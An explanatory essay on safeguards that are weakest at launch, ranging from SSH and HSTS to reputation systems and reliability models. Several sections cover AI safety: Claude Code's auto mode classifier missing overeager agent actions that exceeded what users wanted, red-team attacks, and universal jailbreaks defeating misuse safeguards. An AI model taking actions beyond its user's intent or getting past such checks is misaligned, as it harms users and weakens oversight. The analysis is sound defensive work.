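# Safety mechanisms that are weakest at launch and strengthen with use

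## Safeguards that depend on a record of past use

Many protective systems work better after they have been running for a while. A marketplace can warn buyers about a dishonest seller once earlier buyers have complained, and a bank can spot an unusual payment once it has data on how the customer usually spends. On the first day there are no complaints and no spending history, so the protection is weakest. Designers of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, call this the cold start problem. In their systems it results in a few dull suggestions to a new member. In a marketplace it may result in fraud, because a fraudster can choose to arrive before there is any record to check.

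A *history-dependent safeguard* is one whose strength at a given time depends on the record it has gathered so far. Its *early window* runs from first exposure until it reaches a stated level of protection. *Exposure* is the amount of use or attack that a system faces in a given period. The window's length depends on the level chosen, and the window never ends if the safeguard never reaches that level. For example, a fraud filter that stops 50% of frauds after a week and 90% after a year has a one-week window for the 50% level and a one-year window for the 90% level.

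Let H(t) be the record at time t, and let p(t) be the share of harmful cases that the safeguard stops when it works from that record. For a target level p\*, the early window runs from the first exposure to the earliest time at which p(t) ≥ p\*. A safeguard belongs to this history-dependent family if erasing H(t), with everything else unchanged, would lower p(t). The harm done in the early window depends on both its length and how much exposure falls within it.

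### Classifiers and their two kinds of error

Many of these safeguards contain a *classifier*, an automated system that sorts inputs or outputs into allowed and blocked. A *false negative* is a harmful case that the classifier lets through, and a *false positive* is a harmless case that it blocks or flags. p(t) is one minus the false negative rate. A classifier that blocks everything has p(t) = 1, so a sensible target also limits false positives.

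Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of a classifier for Claude Code, the company's AI programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In auto mode, the classifier checks the riskier commands before they run. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the employee wanted. A fast first filter, tuned to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. A second stage then reasoned at more length about the actions the first had flagged. Together, the two stages blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the overeager ones.

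A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, such as by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. A *universal jailbreak* works for a whole class of harmful requests. When a classifier guards the model, every successful jailbreak is a false negative that the attacker can repeat until someone fixes it.

### Four kinds of record

Reputation systems record which participants delivered the goods, paid, or cheated. Anomaly detectors record normal activity, such as the usual traffic on a company's network, and raise an alarm when events depart from this baseline. Developers use records of attacks for refusal training, which teaches an AI model to turn down harmful requests, and to train classifiers that screen for misuse. Each jailbreak that defenders observe becomes material for the next round of training.

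In *bootstrapped oversight*, the record concerns the overseers themselves. A trusted overseer, human or machine, helps train or check a more capable system, which then becomes an overseer too. The case for trusting the newest overseer rests partly on how reliable the earlier ones were.

A short record weakens each safeguard differently. Users of a marketplace without ratings cannot tell an honest newcomer from a thief. An anomaly detector with a thin baseline tends to flag harmless events because they are missing from that baseline, so its early errors may be false positives as much as false negatives. A misuse classifier with few attacks on record can work well against those attacks but miss the next one. An untried overseer may be sound or unsound, and nobody can yet tell which.

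### Improvement, confidence and decay

Saying that a system "earns trust" with use conflates two changes. The safeguard may improve, or it may stay the same while the people who rely on it become surer of how good it is. Claude Code has an example of each, and also of a safeguard that gets worse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the two-week exercise that produced the improvement. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared a set of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, though it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.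 Over the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The record of attacks used to improve the classifier came from hired testers, so a developer can gather some of this record without waiting for the public to be attacked.

The 17% false negative rate illustrates how confidence in a safeguard can grow without the safeguard improving. The rate is based on 52 actions, about nine of which were misses, so a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. If Anthropic had found the same rate in 520 actions, the interval would have narrowed to about 14% to 21%, but the classifier would have stopped no larger a share of dangerous commands. Under the erasure test, deleting the test results would leave the classifier working just as well, though people would no longer have the same grounds for relying on it. A long run without accidents in a machine that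 nobody has altered likewise gives grounds for confidence without making the machine safer.

Human review tends to get worse as requests accumulate. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked its user to approve each risky command, and Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence of poor review. The company therefore ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the company changed the text of one request to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not vary with session length.

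Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative, and the testers had none of their own code at stake, so the absolute figures may make the classifier look better than it is. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares people tested early with people tested late. But the direction of the change is consistent with earlier experience. Dukhovni (2014) observed in *Opportunistic Security*, an internet standards document, that web security warnings are so frequent that users learn to ignore them.

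Users who approve fewer actions individually may still be paying attention. In Anthropic data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer checking every step and instead intervening when something goes wrong. That may be right, but if an action is irreversible, intervening afterwards is too late.

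The tester study suggests that human reviewers would not reliably cover the early period, when the automated safeguard has the least past use to draw on. Reviewers are freshest then, but even fresh reviewers in the study let through about five in six dangerous commands.

### New arrivals in old systems

A safeguard that depends on a record of past use can be weak whenever something new enters the system, as well as at launch. Research on cold starts distinguishes a new community, where every member and item is unknown, from a new user or item in a community that has plenty of data on the others. The same distinction applies to safeguards. A ten-year-old marketplace has no record of a seller who joined this morning, and a network monitor with years of data has none on a program installed last night. When an AI developer releases a new model version, attackers may find weaknesses that are missing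 from the record of attacks on its predecessor.

A system's age is therefore a poor guide to how much of it is still unprotected. If 1,000 sellers join a marketplace every day and each needs 90 days to build a useful record, about 90,000 sellers lack one on any given day, in the tenth year as much as in the first. A launch is different because nobody has a record yet. Later arrivals enter a system with some history, which designers can often use, for example by carrying an attack classifier over from one model version to the next.

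### Trust on first use

SSH, the Secure Shell protocol, contains a simple safeguard that depends on past use. People use SSH to log in to a distant computer over a network that others may control. Each server has a host key with a public part, which it presents to anyone who connects, and a private part, which it keeps secret. If the user's program, the client, already has the correct public key, it can compare that key with the one the server presents to confirm that it has reached the right server.

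A client often has no way to verify a server's key when it first connects. For that case, Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture*, describe a compromise in which the client accepts the first key unverified, stores it, and compares every later key with the stored one. Engineers call this *trust on first use*. The protection depends on the stored record, since a client that loses its keys must again accept them unverified. Protection against an impostor is almost absent during a client's first connection to each server and nearly full from the second connection on.

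To intercept that first connection, an attacker places a device between client and server and offers the client the attacker's own public key. The client has nothing to compare the key with, so it accepts. The device also opens a second session to the real server, posing as the client, and passes traffic between the two. The attacker can then read and alter everything sent, including the user's name and password. If the user logs in without a password, the device can still capture keystrokes. Someone who only listens on the line gets none of this, because the connection is encrypted even when the client has not verified the key.

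The damage also outlasts the session. *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (2022), a large study of published SSH keys, points out that the client can store the attacker's key as a trusted one. As long as the attacker's device stays in place, the keys match on every later connection, so repeated use neither triggers a warning nor corrects the false entry. The warning appears only when the client connects to the genuine server, whose key doesn't match the stored one. If the attacker first appears at the second connection, the client already has the genuine key and should warn the user that the offered key doesn't match.

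Ylonen and Lonvick knew about this weakness. They advised against allowing unchecked connections by default, but kept the option because no widely used system for distributing keys existed and people would not adopt a secure tool that was hard to use. The older programs that SSH replaced, such as telnet, offered far less protection. Ylonen and Lonvick judged that the option made the internet safer overall, even though it weakened the protocol wherever people used it. Their argument depends on what users would otherwise have done, and it becomes weaker once a convenient way to check keys exists.

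### Supplying the record beforehand

If the client has the right key before it first connects, an interceptor's key won't match, and the first connection is no longer vulnerable. An administrator can publish a fingerprint, a short digest of the key, for users to check by telephone or on paper. *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* examines a way to automate the check by placing fingerprints in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names. This works only if the owner of the name enters the correct records and secures them with DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the directory. In *Perspectives*, Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig describe a system in which "notary" computers observe each server's key from several points on the network and keep a record of it, which a client with no history can consult. An attacker close to one client would have trouble deceiving notaries elsewhere.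 In each arrangement, a new client relies on someone else's record of the key and has to trust whoever supplies it.

The web went through a similar development on a much larger scale. HTTP, the basic protocol for fetching web pages, is unencrypted, and HTTPS is its encrypted form. HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) lets a site instruct a browser to use only HTTPS for a set period, and the browser remembers the instruction. But the instruction arrives during a visit, so it cannot protect the first one. Hodges et al. (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, called this gap the "bootstrap MITM vulnerability", where MITM stands for "man in the middle", meaning an interceptor. The Chromium Projects' *HTTP Strict Transport Security*, a guide from the developers of the software behind Google's Chrome browser, notes that users are vulnerable again after a fresh installation or after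 wiping their stored data.

Hodges and colleagues proposed a preloaded list as the remedy. Chrome now ships with a list of sites that it will contact only over HTTPS, and other major browsers base their lists on it. The browser uses HTTPS from the first visit to a listed site, and if an attacker blocks the secure connection, it shows an error instead of falling back to an insecure one. According to the page where owners submit their sites, also titled *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, a new entry can take several months to reach ordinary users. Removal also takes months, which is a serious problem for an owner who discovers that part of the site cannot support HTTPS. The page now advises against preloading, because browsers such as Chrome and Safari try HTTPS first for every site, and a listing helps only when an active attacker makes that attempt fail.

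That case remained open for unlisted sites. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *HTTPS by default* that an attacker needs only a single insecure page load, however many other sites have moved to HTTPS. In October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Chrome now asks all users by default before it makes an insecure connection. The old "Not Secure" label appeared only after the exposure. The new warning appears beforehand, but it leaves the decision to a user who may have learned to click through warnings, so Chrome shows it sparingly. Chrome does not repeat the warning for an insecure site that the user visits regularly, and in Thompson and colleagues' trial before the change, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

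## How much harm falls in the early period

A safeguard that is weakest at launch does not necessarily let through the most harm at launch. A new system may have few users, few attackers and little worth stealing. To compare periods, let u(t) be the amount of use per day at time t, b(t) the breach rate, meaning the expected number of breaches per unit of use, and h(t) the average harm per breach. The expected harm from launch to time T is

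∫₀ᵀ u(t) × b(t) × h(t) dt,

which is the product of the three quantities, added up over time.

The breach rate depends on how common attacks are as well as on the safeguard. If attacks make up a share a(t) of all use and p(t) is, as before, the share of attacks that the safeguard stops, then the breach rate is b(t) = a(t) × (1 − p(t)). A safeguard that improves from stopping 80% of attacks to stopping 90% halves the breach rate if attacks stay equally common. If attacks become three times as common over the same period, the breach rate rises by half. Harm per breach can also grow. For example, a thief who breaks into a payment service a year after launch may find millions of accounts, compared with a few hundred in the first week.

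### Reliability growth models

Similarly, new machines tend to fail often at first and less often as their builders remove faults. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, explains that faults with high failure rates tend to show up early, while rarer ones take longer to find and remove. J. T. Duane published a simple formula for this pattern in 1964. *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives the failure rate at time t as proportional to t^(−β), so the expected number of failures up to time t is proportional to t^(1−β). NIST lists 0.3 to 0.6 as typical in industry for β, the growth slope.

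Larry Crow, working for the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later gave the formula a statistical basis. The software company JMP, in *Crow AMSAA* (2026), describes the Crow-AMSAA model as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, which means that failures arrive at random but their average rate changes over time. In this model, the rate follows the power law.

Suppose a safeguard's breach rate falls as 1/√t, which is a growth slope of 0.5, and harm per breach stays the same. With constant use, total breaches up to time t grow as √t, so √(1/12), or 29%, of the first year's breaches occur in the first month, compared with 8.3% if the safeguard never improved. If use instead grows in proportion to time, breaches per day grow as t × 1/√t = √t, and the running total grows as t^1.5, so (1/12)^1.5, or about 2.4%, of the year's breaches occur in the first month.

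The 2.4% figure assumes that the safeguard improves with calendar time, however few people use it. Reliability engineers usually measure time by use instead. In the AMSAA model, according to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*, time means the total operating hours of all units on test, or the number of launches for something that works only once. This fits a history-dependent safeguard better, because such a safeguard improves little while it has few users. If monthly use grows in proportion to time, accumulated use grows as t², and the total number of breaches, which follows the square root of accumulated use, grows in proportion to t. Every month then has the same number of breaches, because the growth in use exactly cancels the improvement, and the first month has 8.3% of the total. If use grew faster, breaches would become more frequent even as the safeguard improved.

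The table gives the first month's share of the first year's breaches for three growth slopes.

| Growth slope | Constant use | Growing use, safeguard improves with the calendar | Growing use, safeguard improves with accumulated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 3.1% | 14% |

The launch month can add little to the year's total harm and still be the riskiest time for an individual user to join. With a slope of 0.5 and constant use, a unit of use in the first month is about 3.5 times as likely to end in a breach as the average unit over the year. If use grows, the ratio stays the same when the safeguard improves with calendar time, but rises to 12 when the safeguard improves only with accumulated use.

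The power law gives an infinite breach rate at the moment of launch, so its figure for the first hour is unreliable. It also assumes that improvement never stops, but *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, another NASA paper, warns that growth usually ends at some point. If the safeguard in the constant-use example stopped improving after a month, the first month's share would fall from 29% to 15%. The first month would be no safer, but its share would fall because the later months would be worse, nearly doubling the year's total.

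### The quiet period after a release

Attackers look for faults deliberately and get better at it with practice, so the breach rate can rise after launch even if defenders keep repairing faults. This differs from reliability models, in which faults surface by chance.

Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, looked for this effect in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. They matched 700 releases of 38 popular products, including operating systems, web browsers and server programs, with vulnerabilities disclosed between January 1999 and January 2008. For each release, they measured the time until the first publicly reported vulnerability and the time from the first to the second. If users were most at risk just after a release, the first interval should usually have been shorter than the second.

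The wait for the first vulnerability was longer than the wait between the first and second in 431 releases, or 62%. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, or 1.8 for major releases. If vulnerabilities turned up at random at a steady rate, the first wait would be longer in half of releases. If the rate fell as 1/√t, it would be longer in only about three in ten. So discovery tended to speed up in the period after a release, which is the opposite of what the reliability models predict.

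Clark and colleagues attribute the quiet period mainly to the time attackers need to become familiar with a product. In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability found in a release also affected older versions, so it had gone unnoticed for some time and was unlikely to have been easy to find. The ratio was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was new to that release, which fits the idea that attackers work faster in code they already know. The first discovery might also give attackers tools or methods for finding the next, or draw other attackers to the product.

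These figures cover only public reports, and an attacker who finds a flaw may keep it secret. Growth in the number of users could also produce a quiet start without any learning, because few people examine a program that hardly anyone has installed. Some releases had no quiet period because they shipped with a flaw that was already public. When Clark and colleagues included these, the median wait fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0.

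The quiet period protects only systems that attackers must study first. A dishonest seller needs no special knowledge of a new marketplace, and someone who intercepts first SSH connections can use the same method against every new client. In such cases, the period when the safety mechanism is weakest may well be the most dangerous, unless use is still very low. A new AI model is partly protected, since attackers can try old jailbreaks on it immediately but may need time to find new ones that work only on it.

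### Whether the flaws run out

Attackers' growing familiarity would matter less if each repair left noticeably fewer flaws to find. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that the rate of finding vulnerabilities in a piece of software stays constant over long periods. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter suspected that imprecise dates had affected this result. They re-examined the question in 2006 using OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security.

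Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported over 7.5 years and 15 versions, to the version that introduced each one. Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in the first version studied. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven reliability growth models to the reports, and only one passed their tests of fit and prediction. By that model's estimates, the expected rate fell from 0.051 reports a day at the start to 0.024 at the end, and about two thirds of the old vulnerabilities had been found.

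OpenBSD improved slowly. The median old vulnerability survived for at least 2.6 years, and the decline in reports became statistically significant only after six years. OpenBSD's rate of reports took 7.5 years to halve, whereas a rate that follows 1/√t halves between the first month and the fourth. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenBSD, because its developers had audited it extensively before the study began and had probably removed many of the easier flaws. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how hard people were searching, so reports may have declined because there were fewer flaws or because fewer people were looking for them.

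*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. In both, vulnerabilities per line of code fell with age, though the newest releases may look safer than they are because some of their flaws are still undiscovered. The rate for newly written code fluctuated without a clear trend, so developers were not reliably writing safer code than before. A product that keeps adding features therefore always has some code in its early period.

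After a major security failure drew attention to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, its developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a small number of known vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody has looked very hard.

### AI and the search for flaws in 2026

Searching real software for vulnerabilities became much easier in 2026, because AI agents can now find them without human help. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared the agents' abilities with a decade of public records. From January to October 2026, the main international list of vulnerabilities gained 89,749 entries, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. From July to October, severe flaws at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. *SoK* found no sign that the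 supply of vulnerabilities was running out.

Few entries name the tool behind a discovery, so the share due to AI is unknown. The age of the code is also known for only 2 to 3% of entries outside the Linux kernel. Even so, the old flaws weaken the case for treating a long quiet record as evidence of safety. Some of this software had run for a decade while people searched it with older methods. A better search method can raise an old system's breach rate almost as if the system had just been released. It may also shorten a new system's quiet period, if an AI agent can become familiar with the code in hours. The figures from Clark and colleagues come from releases up to 2007, so their 110-day quiet period is not a reliable basis for planning a launch today.

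Defenders can use the same methods, and may get to use them first. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, these firms more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures. Mosk detected no slowdown in their repair of reported flaws.

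The share of the firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The number exploited did not change, so the share fell in large part because more vulnerabilities were disclosed. Mosk's result is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not lead to more attacks, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. Anthropic also chose the firms, and most of the comparison group were Chinese firms, which work under different disclosure rules. Mosk could see when a firm released a fix but not when its customers installed it.

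That last gap matters because a repair also gives information to attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and may look for related flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes a case in which Microsoft announced a patch for SharePoint, its file-sharing product, and Chinese state attackers began exploiting a similar, still unpatched flaw days later. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI models turned public patches into working attacks within hours. No matching change has appeared in public records so far. The median time from a vulnerability's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities has stayed between two and five days since 2022. In a sample of 1,417 advisories, the median time from report to repair has stayed between 96 and 119 days since 2016. Lbath and colleagues cannot tell whether defenders are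 coping well or attackers have not yet used the new tools on a large scale.

### Response latency and the misuse safety case

If new attacks keep appearing throughout a system's life, much of the harm depends on how long each one works. *Response latency* is the time from the first use of a new attack until a working fix is in place. If an attack causes two breaches a day, a latency of 30 days allows about 60 breaches and a latency of one day allows two. A safeguard with many weaknesses can therefore let through less harm than one with few, if its weaknesses are fixed faster.

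*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes response latency an explicit condition of safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. The paper's example covers a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work towards the harm. The developer protects the assistant with refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans, and retrains on newly found jailbreaks every day.

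The developer first pays a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. This yields a curve of how much time it takes to evade the safeguards for any given number of requests. An "uplift model" then turns the curve into an estimate of risk. Let N be the expected number of attempts per year, D the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time that novices are willing to invest, and s(t) the chance of success after investing time t. The annual risk is

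R = N × D × ∫ s(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards reduce s(t) by delaying progress. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant has a 10% chance of success after 30 days, and evading the safeguards for the same requests adds 60 days. With safeguards, the novice reaches 10% only after 90 days, and fewer people are willing to spend 90 days than 30. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

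The model rests on six assumptions:

- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
- Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing much from making more.

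Clymer and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose the inputs so that the model overestimates the risk. A developer can easily raise the assumed number of attempts per year. Allowing for a rush of attempts after a jailbreak becomes famous is harder, because the rush violates the assumptions of both even spacing and independence.

Testing before launch cannot show whether the safeguards will hold, because many more people look for jailbreaks once the assistant is public. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulated a sudden, complete failure. In the simulation, novices begin attempts to cause harm at random times, and at a chosen moment someone releases a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. Novices already partway through an attempt continue from where they were, but at the faster pace an unprotected assistant allows. Averaging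 many runs gives the level of risk before and after the jailbreak.

With the example settings, risk started to rise quickly but took three months to cross the threshold, because even with full help an attempt takes a long time. The developer in the safety case promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access. This is soon enough to keep the risk below the threshold even if the jailbreak cannot be fixed. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the settings, so a real developer would have to show that it could correct a dangerous deployment before the risk crossed the threshold.

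The simulation also assumes that the assistant behaves like the unprotected version once its safeguards fail, that a novice's further progress depends only on the chance of success already reached and on which assistant is available, and that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. But a widely shared jailbreak might well attract people who would otherwise never have tried, and the threshold would then be reached in less than three months.

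Slow detection can also use up the margin. The period covered by the developer's promise starts when it identifies the rising risk, but the simulated three months start when the jailbreak is released. A jailbreak that circulates privately for more than two months could therefore defeat the argument even if the developer keeps its promise. To shorten this delay, the safety case has the red team keep working after launch, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. Clymer and colleagues also suggest rehearsing the response before launch, when there is no record yet of how long a repair takes.

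The most fragile assumption in the safety case may be that novices would gain nothing from more than three answered requests a day, which rests on expert judgement. This is plausible if the slow part is practical work and each question depends on the result of the last step, but much less so if the user mainly needs information that can be collected in advance. A user with a universal jailbreak could ask hundreds of questions in an afternoon and save the answers, which a later fix would not remove.

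### Harms completed within days

The argument fails for harms that take only days, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that ten attempts begin each month, evenly spaced, and that the developer closes a universal jailbreak 30 days after its release. If an attempt needs 90 days of the assistant's help, nobody who starts after the release can finish in time. If it needs three days, the nine attempts that start in the first 27 days can finish. Closing the jailbreak within one day would also stop the three-day attempts, but not those that take an hour.

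Cyberattacks are an obvious candidate for the fast category, since AI models have produced working exploits within hours in demonstrations. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. A promise to respond quickly gives little protection against such harms, either during the early window or after it. The developer has to limit the damage before the first successful attack, for example by withholding the dangerous capability or admitting only a few users at first.

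## Reputation systems and the treatment of newcomers

A dishonest seller can also do all the harm within days, by taking payments and leaving before the first complaint arrives. A marketplace's designers must therefore decide how its reputation system treats members with no record. Their choice affects honest newcomers and determines what a cheat gains by returning under a new name.

### From a record to a score

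Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, derive a score from elementary statistics. If a member has g good dealings and b bad ones on record, the score is

(g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

This score is the expected share of future dealings that will be good, if every share from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely at the start. A newcomer scores 0.50, a seller with seven good dealings and one bad one scores 0.80, and a seller with ten good dealings and no bad ones scores about 0.92.

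The score does not show how long a seller's record is. A seller with 109 good dealings and nine bad ones scores 0.92, the same as the seller with ten good dealings. Under the formula's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the first seller's true share of good dealings is above 87%, but for the second seller the equivalent threshold is only 76%.

Old reports may also mislead if a member's behaviour changes, so Jøsang and Ismail include a forgetting factor that shrinks the weight of every earlier report when a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, even a perfectly honest seller never has the equivalent of more than ten good reports, so the score cannot rise above 0.92 and every member remains partly a newcomer. However, the score responds quickly to bad behaviour. One bad dealing lowers it from 0.92 to 0.83, while a seller with 1,000 good reports and no forgetting would still score 0.998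 after a bad dealing.

Members can manipulate the reports. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other, and the sale failed only because the buyer became suspicious just before paying. The beta system can give more weight to reports on expensive transactions and less to reports from members with poor reputations, so that a member can no longer use a string of trivial sales to appear trustworthy in an expensive one.

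Two other attacks exploit the ease of creating identities. *Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Under the beta formula, anyone with more bad reports than good scores below a newcomer's 0.50 and can improve by starting again. In a *Sybil attack*, one person creates many false identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities, for example by having them all praise one seller.

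### EigenTrust and its list of trusted peers

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, weight each report by the standing of whoever made it. They designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks, in which members, called peers, download files directly from one another and some peers pass off fake or infected files. The calculation has four steps:

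1. Each peer subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones, separately for every other peer, and counts any negative result as zero.
2. It divides these results by their sum, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Nobody can gain influence by handing out enormous ratings.
3. It asks the peers it trusts about the peers they trust, and weights each answer by its own trust in the peer answering. In symbols, if c_ij is peer i's trust in peer j, its revised trust in peer k is the sum of c_ij × c_jk over all j.
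4. It repeats the question to friends of friends, and so on. Under suitable conditions, every peer arrives at the same list of scores.

A peer's score is the share of time that a random walker on the network would spend at that peer. The walker chooses each next peer with probability proportional to how much the current peer trusts it.

Suppose some colluders trust only one another, while honest peers mistakenly give them 5% of their trust. Once the walker enters the group it cannot leave, so the colluders eventually hold all the trust in the network. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues send the walker back to a short list of pre-trusted peers with probability a at each step. The colluders' share x then settles where x = (1 − a)(x + 0.05(1 − x)), which gives 31% for a = 0.1 and 17% for a = 0.2. Peers who have no opinions yet are treated as trusting the peers on the list. At launch this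 applies to every peer, so all the trust goes to the listed peers.

The protection at launch therefore depends on who is chosen for the list. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing the network's designers and its first few members, who have little reason to wreck what they built. If a colluder gets onto the list, the algorithm keeps sending trust to the colluding group.

In the file-sharing system designed by Kamvar and colleagues, newcomers start with zero trust, the same as known cheats, so a cheat gains nothing by returning under a new identity (whitewashing). Honest newcomers would then never be chosen and could not build a record, so the system picks a peer with zero trust 10% of the time. In simulations where as much as 70% of the network was malicious, fake downloads fell to about 10% of the total, and most of those that remained came from mistakes by honest peers. But Kamvar and colleagues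 left the start-up phase out of their data, so the result describes a network that already has a record. They also assumed that the scores were computed correctly. Peers compute one another's scores by majority vote, which a group with more than 40% of the identities could corrupt. One attacker could create that many identities (a Sybil attack), so Kamvar and colleagues suggest making it take some effort to join.

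### Cheap pseudonyms and dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how much entry has to cost. In each period, members of a large community meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the members. Everyone can see the full history of every identity, but a new identity is free, and nobody can tell a returning cheater from a real newcomer.

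If members had to keep their identities, cooperation would be easy to sustain, because everyone would cheat against whoever misbehaved in the previous period, and misbehaving would gain a member nothing. When new identities are free, a member can cheat, collect a payoff of 2, and return under a new name to be welcomed as a newcomer. Threatening to end all cooperation after a single betrayal would prevent this in theory, but in a large community somebody makes a mistake or acts out of malice in almost every period, so cooperation would soon collapse.

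Friedman and Resnick's solution is *dues*, the poorer treatment that a newcomer accepts until it has built a record. Newcomers cooperate with everyone. Established members cooperate with one another but cheat a newcomer with probability q. A member who breaks these rules can at best take a new name and be treated as a newcomer again.

The smallest q that deters cheating follows from comparing two amounts. Cheating brings a one-time gain of 1. The cheat then has to spend the next period as a newcomer. With negligible errors, an established member expects 1 + αq per period and a newcomer expects 1 − 2q(1 − α), a difference of q(2 − α). The cheat is still in the community next period with probability 1 − α. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if

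(1 − α) × q × (2 − α) ≥ 1.

If 10% of members leave each period, q must be at least 0.585. Established members then cheat newcomers in about 59% of their meetings, a newcomer's expected payoff in the first period falls to about −0.05, and average payoffs across the community are 5.3% below full cooperation. The average loss from dues is α/(2 − α), where α is the share of members who leave each period, so it grows with the share of newcomers, from 0.5% if 1% of members leave each period to 14% if a quarter do.

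Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other arrangement can do much better than dues. In any equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no member gains by deviating, established members must on average expect enough more than newcomers to make a restart unattractive. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for established members to take from newcomers. When an established member cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the established member gains 1, for a total loss of 1. If two newcomers cheat each other, they lose 2 in total and established members gain nothing. In the limit of a large population and rare errors, the best achievable average is exactly the average under dues. The proof assumes free identities and a small but persistent rate of mistakes.

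### Dues in money

Suppose a seller takes $200 for an order and sends nothing, gaining $180 more than the $20 an honest sale would have earned. If there is a 10% chance the seller would have left the marketplace anyway, dues must be at least $180/0.9 = $200 to make cheating and rejoining unprofitable.

Resnick, Zeckhauser, Swanson and Lockwood (2006) estimated the discount new sellers face in a field experiment on eBay. An established dealer sold matched lots of old postcards, some under his own name and some under new identities, and buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for those under his own name. On a $200 item, that is about $16, so a new seller would need 13 discounted sales to pay $200 in dues. An honest beginner would earn less than $4 on each of these sales.

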